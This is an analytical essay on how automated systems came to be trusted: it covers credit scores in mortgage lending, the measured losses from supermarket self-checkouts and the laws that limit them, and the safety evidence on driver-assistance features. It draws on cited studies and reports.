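Before credit scoring, credit managers at banks and shops judged whether applicants seemed organised, mature and responsible, and could turn them away for their race or sex, or on suspicion of a drinking problem. According to a Duke University memo on the history of mortgage underwriting, the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, instructed its appraisers in the 1930s to mark down homes in minority areas. Later, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used "knock-out rules", which excluded a loan if any one figure, such as the borrower's debts relative to income, was over a limit. A large deposit or a spotless record could not make up for high debts under these rules, as it can in a statistical model.

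According to the Duke memo, tests by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed that their models predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, provided the information entered was correct. This is the most important evidence in favour of adoption, though it came from the two companies promoting the models. It is consistent with the many experiments in which simple formulas beat expert judgement, including the forecasting tasks that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used to study algorithm aversion.

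Bankers also argued that scores let them approve more people. Paul Smith of the American Bankers Association said in the San Francisco Fed's collection that bankers he consulted were making home loans they could not have made or resold before. For example, a strong score could allow a smaller deposit. He also cited a 1999 settlement between the Department of Justice and Deposit Guaranty Bank over discrimination that arose because loan officers were free to override the scores.

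James Wheaton, who helped to run a non-profit lender in Chicago, argued in the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* that scores predicted less well for low-income borrowers. Many of them had borrowed from expensive subprime lenders because no bank had a branch nearby, and that kind of borrowing lowered their scores. He had also noticed that scores fell at once after bad news but rose slowly after good news. His organisation assessed people individually and made about 500 loans a year. That suggests careful human judgement can serve such borrowers well, but it does not show that a national lender could do the same for millions of applicants.

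### What happened when lenders leaned on the number

Lenders and investors came to treat 620 as a dividing line even in the subprime market, which Freddie Mac's letter had not covered. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this line as a natural experiment. A borrower who scores 621 is almost the same risk as one who scores 619, and if anything slightly safer, but lenders could sell loans just above 620 to investors much more easily. Among subprime loans for which lenders had asked for little proof of income, those just above the line defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often than those just below it. The researchers' explanation is that lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

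Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They argued that lenders looked more closely at applicants below 620 because they had adopted it as a rule for their own screening, not because loans above it were easier to sell. The dispute matters more for regulating loan sales than for judging the reliability of scores, since on both accounts lenders checked people just above the line less carefully, and those people defaulted more than those just below it. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' cockpit experiments also checked less when they had automation, but they were busy with other tasks, while lenders saved money by checking less and often left the loss to someone else.

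Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. The borrower's score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained less than a tenth of the variation in interest rates in the late 1990s, but nearly half by 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set rates using only the facts that investors would see, and ignored what else they knew about the borrower. Among people with the same score, those who got loans therefore became riskier over time. A default model fitted to the earlier loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially for borrowers for whom the reported figures were least informative.

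Here the lenders' own reliance on the model made it less accurate, whereas the recession in the table above raises everyone's risk whether or not lenders use scores. The model had looked accurate in the 1990s partly because loan officers were also rejecting applicants with good numbers but bad prospects. Lenders could not have seen this in the past data, because all of it came from lenders who were still checking. Falling house prices also caused many of the defaults after 2006, so the model's failure only partly explains the financial crisis.

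Thomas Fitzgibbon of Manufacturers Bank in Chicago warned early on, in the St. Louis Fed's collection, that a model needs the most attention when a lender first starts using it, because the lender has few repayment results that could reveal a problem. He added that this upkeep is easy to neglect.

### Errors that borrowers pay for

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required credit bureaus to take care that their files were accurate. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, gave Congress the first large national measurement of errors in those files. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three national bureaus. About 26 per cent found at least one error that could have affected their score, and 21 per cent disputed something and got at least one report changed. The score changed for 13 per cent. For about 5 per cent, it rose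 enough to put them in a lower risk class, where a loan would probably cost less.

Most errors therefore did not matter much, and a lender with thousands of loans could treat them as noise. But if the sample was typical, a 5 per cent rate among some 200 million Americans with credit files means that about ten million people were at risk of paying more because of a mistake. Lenders have little reason to look for these people, since borrowers who overpay are profitable customers.

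Credit scores can be noisier for some groups even if every entry in their files is correct. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that scores were about 5 per cent less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10 per cent less accurate for people in the lowest fifth of incomes. Most of the difference arose because these borrowers' files tend to contain less information. Fitting the model to each group separately did little to help. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approval rates. Their finding is compatible with the Federal Reserve's, because a score can overestimate a group's creditworthiness on average and still fail to identify the many people in it who would repay.

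Other people have no score at all. According to *Risks and Opportunities in Expanding Mortgage Credit Availability Through New Credit Scores* (Parrent and Haman, 2017), a traditional FICO score requires, among other things, at least one account that is six months old and some activity in the past six months. The paper cites a 2015 estimate that nearly 45 million American adults did not qualify, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which produced the estimate, has since lowered it. FICO paid for the research, which argued against VantageScore, a rival that the three credit bureaus had created in 2006. VantageScore scored people with very short or old files. By its own figures, its Gini coefficient was about 55 for these newly scored people and between 73 and 79 overall. This means that, given one good borrower and one bad one, it would rank the good one higher about 77 per cent of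 the time among the newly scored and 87 to 90 per cent of the time overall. Whether 77 per cent is good enough depends on whether a careful loan officer would otherwise assess these people or they would be refused automatically.

### Replacing the old mortgage score

Mortgage lenders kept using the same scores long after newer ones existed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on a set of old versions of the FICO score, known together as Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years when their regulator approved replacements in October 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal. The regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), chose FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use records of how a person's debts have changed over time, while Classic FICO uses a single snapshot, and both can count rent payments. The agency planned to switch in early 2024 but postponed the change to late 2025 after objections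 from the industry and members of Congress, as HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* explains.

In July 2025 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0. Four months later the two companies still did not accept it, according to Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025), and lenders were waiting to learn what fees would go with each score. A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and in September Pulte opened the new score to every lender that sells to the two companies. Under Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026), lenders that are not ready may keep using Classic FICO.

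Use of VantageScore then rose quickly. The company's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), put its share of newly securitised mortgages at 5 per cent in September and more than 20 per cent in October. Fannie Mae said 37 per cent of the conventional applications created in its underwriting system in September included the new score, according to *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). Bolivar also puts the share of mortgages in the pilot at more than 9 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 5 per cent in September, so the exact pace is uncertain. Most loans still use Classic FICO. The regulator plans to retire Classic FICO in September 2028, when FICO 10T becomes widely available, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*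 (Baynes, 2026). That would be six years after the regulator approved the replacements.

The rush seems to owe more to price and loan terms than to better prediction. Pulte complained that FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800 per cent since 2020. Lenders also found that some borrowers got better terms with VantageScore. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Until October 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use one fee table for both scores with no deduction.

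Parrent and Haman warned in 2017 that 620 on one scale does not mean the same risk as 620 on the other, and that competing scores could start a race to the bottom. FICO had an obvious interest in that argument, but part of it is simple statistics. If both scores measure a borrower's true risk with independent errors of about 30 points, someone who always picks the higher score will overstate borrowers' creditworthiness by about 17 points on average, even if neither score is biased. Scores drawn from the same files share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. If three-quarters of the variation in the errors is common to both, the overstatement falls to about 8 points.

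The evidence that the new scores predict better is mixed. VantageScore published a comparison using loans from 2019 to borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that this group was narrow and that the comparison combined the bureaus' data differently for the two scores. The first objection has a clear statistical basis, because limiting a sample to part of one score's range leaves that score less room to tell borrowers apart, while its rival keeps most of its range. An opinion article in National Mortgage News said that VantageScore's advantage disappeared on the full set of loans, where Classic FICO was slightly ahead on two of three measures and the differences were small on all three.

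The full set has a milder form of the same problem, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mostly bought loans to people who scored at least 620 on Classic FICO. In July 2026 they released 12 years of loan records with FICO 10T scores attached. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (2026), by the actuarial firm Milliman, used these records, and FICO says that 10T beat VantageScore 4.0 on every measure. Lenders nevertheless adopted VantageScore first because it was the one they were allowed to use.

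VantageScore 4.0 was also built with some machine learning, which can find patterns that a simple sum of weights would miss. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on American mortgages. The newer models predicted default somewhat better overall, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from them. This was mainly because the newer models were more flexible, and much less because they inferred a borrower's race from other data. A more accurate score can therefore widen the differences in what people pay for credit.

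### Who accepted it

Until about 2000, most Americans could not find out their own credit scores. FICO discouraged lenders from revealing them, arguing that people would misunderstand them. In 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing customers their scores, and California passed a law requiring mortgage lenders to disclose them. Congress gave all Americans the right to see a score in 2003. By then scoring had been standard in credit cards for well over a decade, so any borrowers who consented to it did so without knowing their scores or how lenders used them. Applicants who objected would have had trouble finding a lender that did not use scores.

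*Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, asked about an automated personal finance score that companies would use to decide whom to offer loans and other services. Some 68 per cent called it unacceptable, including many who expected it to work. About half of respondents thought such a program would be effective at identifying good customers, but little more than a third thought it would be fair to consumers.

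The survey is weaker evidence about ordinary credit scores than it may seem. Pew's imaginary score drew on many kinds of data about people's behaviour, while a FICO score uses only credit records, and some respondents were objecting to the loss of privacy. The question also didn't mention the loan officer who would otherwise make the decision. Still, it is hard to find a date when American borrowers approved of scoring, and lenders' use of it grew from the 1950s onwards without depending on borrowers' approval.

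European law gives borrowers slightly more control. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, to explain her score. It told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection law allows such decisions only in certain cases, such as when a national law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, and generally gives people the right to have a human intervene. Without the ruling, the bureau could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said it did not know how the score worked.

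The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further and classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and allow human oversight, and lenders will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them until December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, European lenders can use such systems without meeting these requirements.

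## Self-checkout: losses measured decades after the first machines

Unlike lenders, who could test a credit score on old loans before relying on it, supermarkets had no records on which to test self-checkout, because customers had never scanned their own groceries. Few chains measured the results once customers started doing so, which is surprising because the shops chose the machines and bear most of the losses.

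### How the machines fail and who pays

At a standard self-checkout, the shopper scans each barcode, selects loose produce from a list on the screen, puts everything in a bagging area and pays. Many machines also weigh the bagging area, and stop and call an attendant if the weight differs from the expected weight of the scanned items. Some shops instead let shoppers scan items as they walk around, using a phone or a handheld scanner lent by the shop.

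A missed scan happens when an item goes into the bag without registering, perhaps because the shopper is stealing it or the barcode would not read. Shoppers can also pick the wrong product on the screen, such as carrots when they have grapes. In a walkaway, the shopper leaves without paying, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they don't notice that the reader has declined their contactless card.

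The *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, by the criminologist Matt Hopkins, has the broadest figures on how often this happens. ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies stock losses, commissioned it, and 39 retailers supplied data. The table's rates of walkaways and calls for help are quoted from the report in *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) by Everseen, which sells software that detects missed scans. The other figures come from a summary by the University of Leicester, Hopkins's employer.

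| Failure | How often | Average cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% of transactions | €2.50 | The shop, and honest shoppers whom staff suspect |
| Wrong item chosen | About 0.2% of transactions | €1.50 | The shop if the chosen item is cheaper, the shopper if it is dearer |
| Walkaway | About 0.9% of transactions | €88 | The shop, and shoppers who thought they had paid |
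| Call for help | About 10% of transactions | Time | The shopper and the attendant |

The walkaway figures can't all describe a typical shop. Ninety walkaways of €88 in every 10,000 transactions would cost 79 cents per transaction. But in ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, a 2025 survey of 18 retailers, those that measured walkaways typically put them at 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of self-checkout sales. Both figures can be right only if the average basket is worth more than €110, which is implausible for machines that mostly handle small purchases. Several retailers in the survey admitted that they had no reliable data.

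Shoppers lose money when they scan an item twice, and they lose time when the machine stops unnecessarily, for example when their own bag triggers the weight check. A shop can avoid these false alarms by turning the check off. *Self-Checkout in Retail* (ECR Retail Loss, 2018) reports that two large retailers had done so to reduce the number of alerts. Parasuraman and Riley described operators who learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, whereas these retailers turned the alarm off themselves. Their customers waited less, but the machines let more unscanned items through.

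### From one Kroger store to half of all transactions

David Humble, the president of an American electronics firm, built a self-checkout prototype in the early 1980s after waiting in a long queue at a Florida grocery shop. The first automated checkouts went into a Kroger supermarket in Atlanta in 1986, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* (2022). Some histories instead start with a machine at a Price Chopper supermarket in New York State in 1992.

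Growth was slow for about a decade. Around 2001, Supermarket News reported that Optimal Robotics, a Montreal company, had installed its 5,000th machine and that about 1,250 shops had its system. Its machines had handled 350 million transactions since 1995. A former Kroger executive on Optimal's board recalled that many chains had expected self-checkout to fail because customers would see it as worse service. Optimal's president said chains changed their minds because workers were scarce and the machines proved to work, cutting labour costs and pleasing customers. Neither he nor Kroger's spokesman mentioned stock losses.

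By the end of 2019 Europe had about 117,000 machines, fewer than 3,000 of them in Germany. Estimates of self-checkout use in the United States differ widely. Baker, a vice president of the food retailers' association FMI, put it at 30 per cent of transactions in 2021, nearly double its share in 2018, and said the share held steady in 2022. Convenience Store News' *Merchandising Strategies Shift With Rise of Self-Checkout* (2022) reported that VideoMining, which analyses shoppers' behaviour, put it at 53 per cent of grocery transactions in the same year. Hopkins's figure for 2026 is 54 per cent.

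The estimates count different shops. FMI surveys retailers, while VideoMining records checkouts in a panel of its partners' shops. Hopkins's 54 per cent covers only shops that have the machines, in eleven or so countries. If VideoMining's panel also consisted mainly of shops with many machines, both American figures could be right. A rate of 53 per cent in those shops would produce 30 per cent overall if they handled 57 per cent of all transactions and the other shops had no self-checkout. FMI found that 96 per cent of the retailers it surveyed offered self-checkout, but a chain can offer it in only some of its shops. Because the estimates cover different shops, FMI's 30 per cent for 2021 and Hopkins's 54 per cent for 2026 don't show that use nearly doubled again.

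These figures also count transactions rather than money. Neerman (2026), in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that the 54 per cent of transactions in Hopkins's estimate made up only 41 per cent of sales. The average self-checkout basket was therefore worth about 59 per cent as much as the average basket at a staffed till. At the same ratio, FMI's 30 per cent of transactions would be about 20 per cent of sales. Self-checkout may therefore have handled between a fifth and two-fifths of American grocery sales in 2021, depending on which estimate is more accurate.

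### Twenty-five years with little evidence of losses

Shops had reason to worry about losses, since they were trusting customers to scan and pay for everything they took. In *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (2011), Adrian Beck, a criminologist at Leicester, drew on case studies and a survey of employees and concluded that the available data suggested little effect on shrink, the share of sales that a shop loses to theft, error and waste. He did not take this as proof that the machines were safe, and advised shops to design self-checkout areas that staff could easily watch. A manager who read the study could still reasonably have concluded that the losses were small.

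Researchers found larger losses when they looked at shopping trips instead of company totals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports in *Crime of Opportunity* that Beck and Hopkins analysed nearly 12 million trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015 and found that self-checkouts raised losses by 122 per cent, to 3.9 per cent of turnover. The study's title refers to mobile scanning, however, so the figure is probably weak evidence about ordinary fixed machines.

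Beck's 2018 study for ECR Retail Loss finally contradicted the assumption that fixed machines cause no extra loss. It drew on 13 retailers, and NCR, which makes the machines, paid for part of it. At three grocers, shops with self-checkout had 33 to 147 per cent more shrink than shops without it. The 147 per cent figure came from 32 shops whose machines had no weight check. The same grocer's 740 shops with the check had 52 per cent more shrink than its shops with no machines. At a non-grocery retailer with at most four machines per shop and a supervisor watching them closely, the difference was 8 per cent.

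Beck could not match the shops with and without machines, so busier or more crime-prone shops may account for some of the gap. But in a second comparison, across about 2,000 shops, those that put more transactions through the machines also lost more stock.

Measuring these losses took 32 years partly because retailers work out shrink by comparing the stock they should have with the stock they count, often once a year. When a bottle of wine is missing, they can't tell whether a shopper slipped it past a scanner, an employee took it or the supplier never delivered it. Priorities also contributed to the delay. Someone at one retailer told Beck that "there was no conversation about risk" when the machines arrived, and someone at another said the development team blamed other causes when losses rose. Staff who wanted to cut labour costs took the lack of data as permission to continue.

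Some retailers did check for losses, but with a method that missed most errors. Handheld scanners let a shop audit customers before they pay, usually by rescanning a few items from the trolley. Five companies ran 17 million of these partial checks and found errors in 2.88 per cent of them. One retailer rescanned every item for nearly 20,000 randomly chosen customers and found errors in 43.4 per cent of baskets. Net losses were 0.31 per cent of handheld sales on the partial checks and 4.68 per cent on the full checks. The full checks came from a single company, so the true average may be lower, but the partial checks made the system look much more reliable than it was.

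A low error rate per item is enough to produce results like these. Beck calculated that a shopper with 20 items has a 30 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If mistakes are independent, the error rate is about 1.8 per cent per item, since 1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰ is about 0.30. With 50 items the chance is 60 per cent. A shop could have measured that rate to within 20 per cent by checking about 5,300 items, or a few hundred trolleys.

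Even that would not show that cashiers do better. They miss scans too, and some deliberately don't charge their friends. Beck had no data on how much loss the shops avoided by closing staffed tills, and he did not subtract what they saved on wages.

### Checking the 2018 rule

Beck estimated from his evidence, as a rule of thumb, that each 1 per cent of sales that passes through fixed machines adds one basis point, or 0.01 per cent of sales, to a shop's shrink. In effect, this assumes that goods worth 1 per cent of the machines' takings go unpaid for. If half of all sales go through the machines, the extra loss is 50 basis points, or 0.5 per cent of sales. He described this as a 75 per cent rise from the grocery average he used, which was about 0.67 per cent of sales.

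The rule rested partly on Beck's judgement. Video analysis of €72 billion of self-checkout sales had found unscanned goods worth 0.44 per cent of those sales. Beck raised the figure to 1 per cent to allow for walkaways, wrong items and other losses that the video could not detect, citing his interviews and his own experience. The summary also switches from half of sales to half of transactions. At the basket sizes in Hopkins's data, half of transactions would be only about 37 per cent of sales, so the extra loss would be 0.37 per cent of sales, a rise of 55 per cent.

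Four years later Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, applied the same rule to a grocer with shrink of 1.5 per cent and put the rise at 30 per cent, though the exact figure is closer to 33 per cent. The estimated extra loss was the same as before, but the starting level of shrink was different, so it is safer to compare studies by the extra loss as a share of sales than by the percentage rise.

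| Comparison | Extra loss, % of sales | Starting level, % of sales | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule, half of sales by machine | 0.50 | 0.67 | 75% |
| The same rule as restated in 2022 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 2018 data, shops with 55–60% of transactions by machine against shops in the low 30s | 0.21 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 2026 data, first year after installation | 0.26 | About 1.2 | 22% |
| 2026 data, British shops with machines against shops without | 0.61 | 1.35 | 45% |

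The 31 per cent in the third row is measured from shops that already put about a third of their transactions through machines. The extra loss is 0.21 per cent of sales over about 25 percentage points of use, or roughly 0.8 basis points per point, which is close to the one basis point in Beck's rule.

### Losses since 2018

The 22 per cent rise in Hopkins's report comes from comparing losses before and after the machines arrived, across eight grocers and 1,300 shops according to Everseen. This is better evidence than Beck's comparison of unmatched shops, though the figure would also include any general rise in shoplifting that year. The British gap of 0.61 is more doubtful because shops that get machines may differ in size and location from those that don't. Everseen divides the gap by the higher figure and reports it as a 31 per cent difference.

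For a grocer with a net margin of 2 to 4 per cent, an extra loss of 0.26 per cent of sales equals 6.5 to 13 per cent of profit. But the machines may still pay for themselves. In a supermarket with annual sales of €20 million, the loss is €52,000, roughly the cost of one or two full-time cashiers. Retailers who kept buying machines after 2018 may have known about the losses and accepted them because the machines were still cheaper than the cashiers they replaced.

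Total losses were no higher in 2026 than in 2018, which Convenience Store took to mean that the industry was learning to manage the machines. The Grocer, reporting on the same study, wrote that self-checkout losses had grown as a share of total store sales. Both can be true if other losses fell, or if shoppers moved from tills to machines and made their errors there instead. Everseen quotes an estimate that losses in 2024 were 0.46 per cent of self-checkout sales, close to the 0.44 per cent that Beck's cameras recorded for missed scans alone. If the two figures are comparable, the machines had become little more reliable while people were using them more.

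Retailers still do not know how much of the loss is theft. The estimates they gave Hopkins ranged from 6 to 80 per cent. In Beck's 2022 survey of 93 retailers, which Everseen helped to fund, the average estimate was 48 per cent. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss said that most of the loss comes from ordinary people's mistakes, but the estimates vary too widely to establish this. When a screen asks shoppers to check or rescan an item, they correct the error more than 80 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show whether they had made an honest mistake or were stealing and realised that someone might be watching.

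### Choosing the machine or having no choice

Hopkins's summary describes self-checkout as customers' preferred way to pay, mainly on the evidence that 54 per cent of transactions go through it. But that share also depends on how many staffed tills are open. VideoMining found that the share of American grocery tills that were self-checkouts grew by 32 per cent between 2019 and 2021, when use also surged, according to FMI. The pandemic also gave people a reason to avoid cashiers. Baker took the steady share in 2022 as a sign that shoppers still liked having the option, but use would also have held steady if shops had not reopened their staffed tills.

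In an experiment reported in *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (2008), Machel Reinders, Pratibha Dabholkar and Ruud Frambach found that people who had to use self-service thought worse of both the technology and the company than people who had a choice, and were therefore less inclined to use the service again or speak well of it. Offering an employee to fall back on offset the harm, and experience with self-service in general reduced it somewhat. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions, so it cannot show how many people would leave a supermarket that closed its staffed tills. The results suggest that customers' goodwill towards a shop can fall even while many of them use its self-service machines.

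Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of shoppers would rather not use self-checkout machines. DW cites a 2018 Canadian study in which a quarter of respondents refused to use them even for small purchases. In VideoMining's data, 63 per cent of shoppers aged 56 and over used staffed tills more than machines. Pat McCarthy, a 69-year-old British pensioner, collected 120,000 signatures on a petition asking Tesco to bring back staffed tills, arguing that many disabled people found the machines hard to use. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-Checkout a Failed Experiment?* includes a warning that customers pushed onto machines by understaffing will eventually shop elsewhere, especially if prices don't fall.

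Most people who use self-checkout probably choose it for a few items, since it is often quicker than queuing. The adoption figures don't properly measure preference, because they don't isolate the occasions when both kinds of till are open and the queues are equally long. They are also weak evidence of reliability. Shoppers rarely learn about missed scans, so the losses give them no reason to trust the machines less. In a survey by The Grocer, nearly 40 per cent of British shoppers said they had failed to scan at least one item, but the shop bore the loss.

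### Removals, limits and better supervision

Several chains have removed or restricted self-checkout, for different reasons. Booths, a small supermarket chain in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove self-checkouts from all but two of its stores, after customers complained that the machines were slow, unreliable and impersonal. Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed them from about 12,000 stores in 2024 to reduce losses. Target limited most of its machines to ten items in March 2024 and said this made checkout faster.

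An item limit reduces the number of baskets with errors mainly because it keeps the baskets small. In the full audits of shoppers using handheld scanners, about 26 per cent of baskets with fewer than 15 items contained an error, compared with 68 per cent of those with 57 or more. An item in a small basket may be just as likely to involve an error as one in a large basket. The limit sends large baskets to a cashier, which helps the shop only if the cashier makes fewer mistakes.

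*Walmart says goodbye to self-checkout lanes* (Sanles, 2026) reported that Walmart was remodelling 650 stores and changing how customers pay. The headline probably overstates the change, because Walmart has about 4,600 stores in the United States, and removing the machines from all 650 would still leave them in most of the others. Shops more commonly keep fewer machines and watch them more closely. Food Trade News (2025) described shops replacing large banks of kiosks with two or three machines beside a single employee.

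Some evidence suggests that such measures work. Hopkins reported that one retailer's walkaways fell by 28 per cent after it installed exit gates, and that losses fell by 12 per cent with screens showing shoppers their own image and by 9 per cent with software that detects missed scans. Everseen quotes the report as saying that extra training for supervisors reduced a shop's shrink by 0.23 per cent of sales, almost as much as the average first-year loss from installing the machines. These results come from individual retailers, who are more likely to share a success than a failure.

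*The Shrink Story Is Changing* (Cosgrove, 2026) reports that American grocers were also less worried about self-checkout losses in 2026 than a year earlier. Target and Dollar General told investors early in 2026 that shrink was falling. Kroger, which has kept its machines, and the clothing discounter TJX said the same, so removing or limiting self-checkout can't explain the whole improvement.

### Laws aimed at theft and laws aimed at jobs

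In August 2025, Long Beach, California, passed the first American ordinance to set staffing levels for self-checkout. Since 21 September 2025, larger grocery and drug stores there have had to provide one employee for every three machines, limit self-checkout to 15 items, and open a staffed till before they switch on any machine. *Clean Up at Self-Service Checkout* (2025), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, describes the ordinance's aims as improving public safety and reducing retail theft.

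The city had little evidence to support that aim. In *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, city manager Modica (2025) told the council that Long Beach had no local data linking theft to self-checkout. Modica noted that the proposal relied on surveys such as Beck's, which covered 93 retailers in 25 countries. Police had recorded 753 shoplifting reports in early 2025, down from 819 in the same months of 2024 but well above 417 in 2023. Modica could not tell whether the recent fall reflected less theft, less reporting or changes in state law.

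The ordinance, sponsored by the union that represents local grocery workers, also had a labour purpose. The union's political director told LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation* that staff sometimes supervised five or six lanes, which frustrated customers and made theft easier. A spokesman for the California Grocers Association called the theft argument a misnomer, because most shops discourage employees from confronting thieves. That is a fair objection to the idea that staff will catch thieves, but it doesn't address deterrence. Beck's interviewees thought a visible, attentive supervisor was the best protection a self-checkout area could have.

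In August 2026 the city published its first review, based on 13 managers and company representatives. *Why self-checkout lanes have been closing* (Donegan, 2026) reports that ten of the 13 stores had closed their self-checkouts completely and the others had restricted them. Managers complained of longer queues, confusing rules about locked items, and disputes over whether each piece of fruit counts towards the 15-item limit. Unions said the law had lightened workloads and made stores safer. Donegan's account gives no figures for theft or shrink before and after the law, so the review shows how the stores responded but not whether the ordinance achieved its stated aim. The closures prove only that the machines were no longer worth running under these rules, not that they had been unprofitable before.

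Rhode Island's law is more openly about jobs. When the governor held a ceremonial signing in June 2026, its House sponsor, Megan Cotter, called self-checkout "a jobs issue" and said grocery companies hoped the public would continue to slowly accept it, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). The Senate sponsor stressed long waits for help, especially for elderly customers. From January 2027, grocery stores must have one staffed till for every three self-checkouts in operation, except before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m., and anyone monitoring the machines must have no other duties. The 2023 version of the bill would have required one staffed till per machine and limited stores to eight machines, according to Legal Newsline.

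Other Californian cities have followed Long Beach. Costa Mesa's ordinance took effect in April 2026, and the council will review its effects in 2027 (City of Costa Mesa, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*). In October, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*). Such rules protect the choice of a human cashier, which many reluctant shoppers want, but they set no limit on errors. A store in Rhode Island could comply by opening more staffed tills while its machines missed as many scans as before.

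## Driver assistance: popular features and the search for a safety benefit

A missed scan costs a shop a few euros, but a failure of driver assistance can kill the driver or someone in another car. Buyers and regulators therefore had strong reasons to look early for evidence of a safety benefit. They have found it for automatic emergency braking, but not yet for the features that steer.

### Three features in one car

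Automatic emergency braking uses a radar, a camera or both to track the vehicle ahead. If a collision looks likely, it warns the driver, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows to keep a set distance from the car in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

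Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together make up partial driving automation, in which the system steers and controls speed but the driver must keep watching the road. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Volvo's Pilot Assist are Level 2 systems. So is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but still needs a driver ready to take over at any moment.

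Most drivers who use emergency braking and similar crash-avoidance features leave them on all the time because they rarely intrude, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American car insurers fund. But drivers have to switch on partial automation each time they want it, and most do so only occasionally. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it, as standard or as an option, so the number of cars that have it overstates how much people use it.

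Carmakers adopted emergency braking after testing it. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a research project that began in 2007. By 2011 the project had shown that the technology could prevent or soften rear-end collisions but did not respond reliably to vehicles crossing the car's path. In 2016, 20 carmakers with 99 per cent of the American market promised to make the brakes standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022. At the time, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) expected them to cut rear-end crashes by 40 per cent. Acceptance here followed the evidence, although the carmakers made the decision and most buyers got the brakes with the car.

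### The Nissan and BMW records

The best evidence on partial automation compares cars of the same model with different equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, looked at insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 per cent lower for cars with a collision warning and emergency braking, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist lowered them further. For BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, those claims were 13 per cent lower with emergency braking and 25 per cent lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, did not lower them further by a statistically significant amount.

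Insurance claims are an imprecise measure because they include every bump in a car park and don't show whether the system was on. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and counted only the types of crash these features might prevent. For the Rogue, the raw results seemed to favour partial automation.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Rear-end crashes, compared with cars without these features |
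|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

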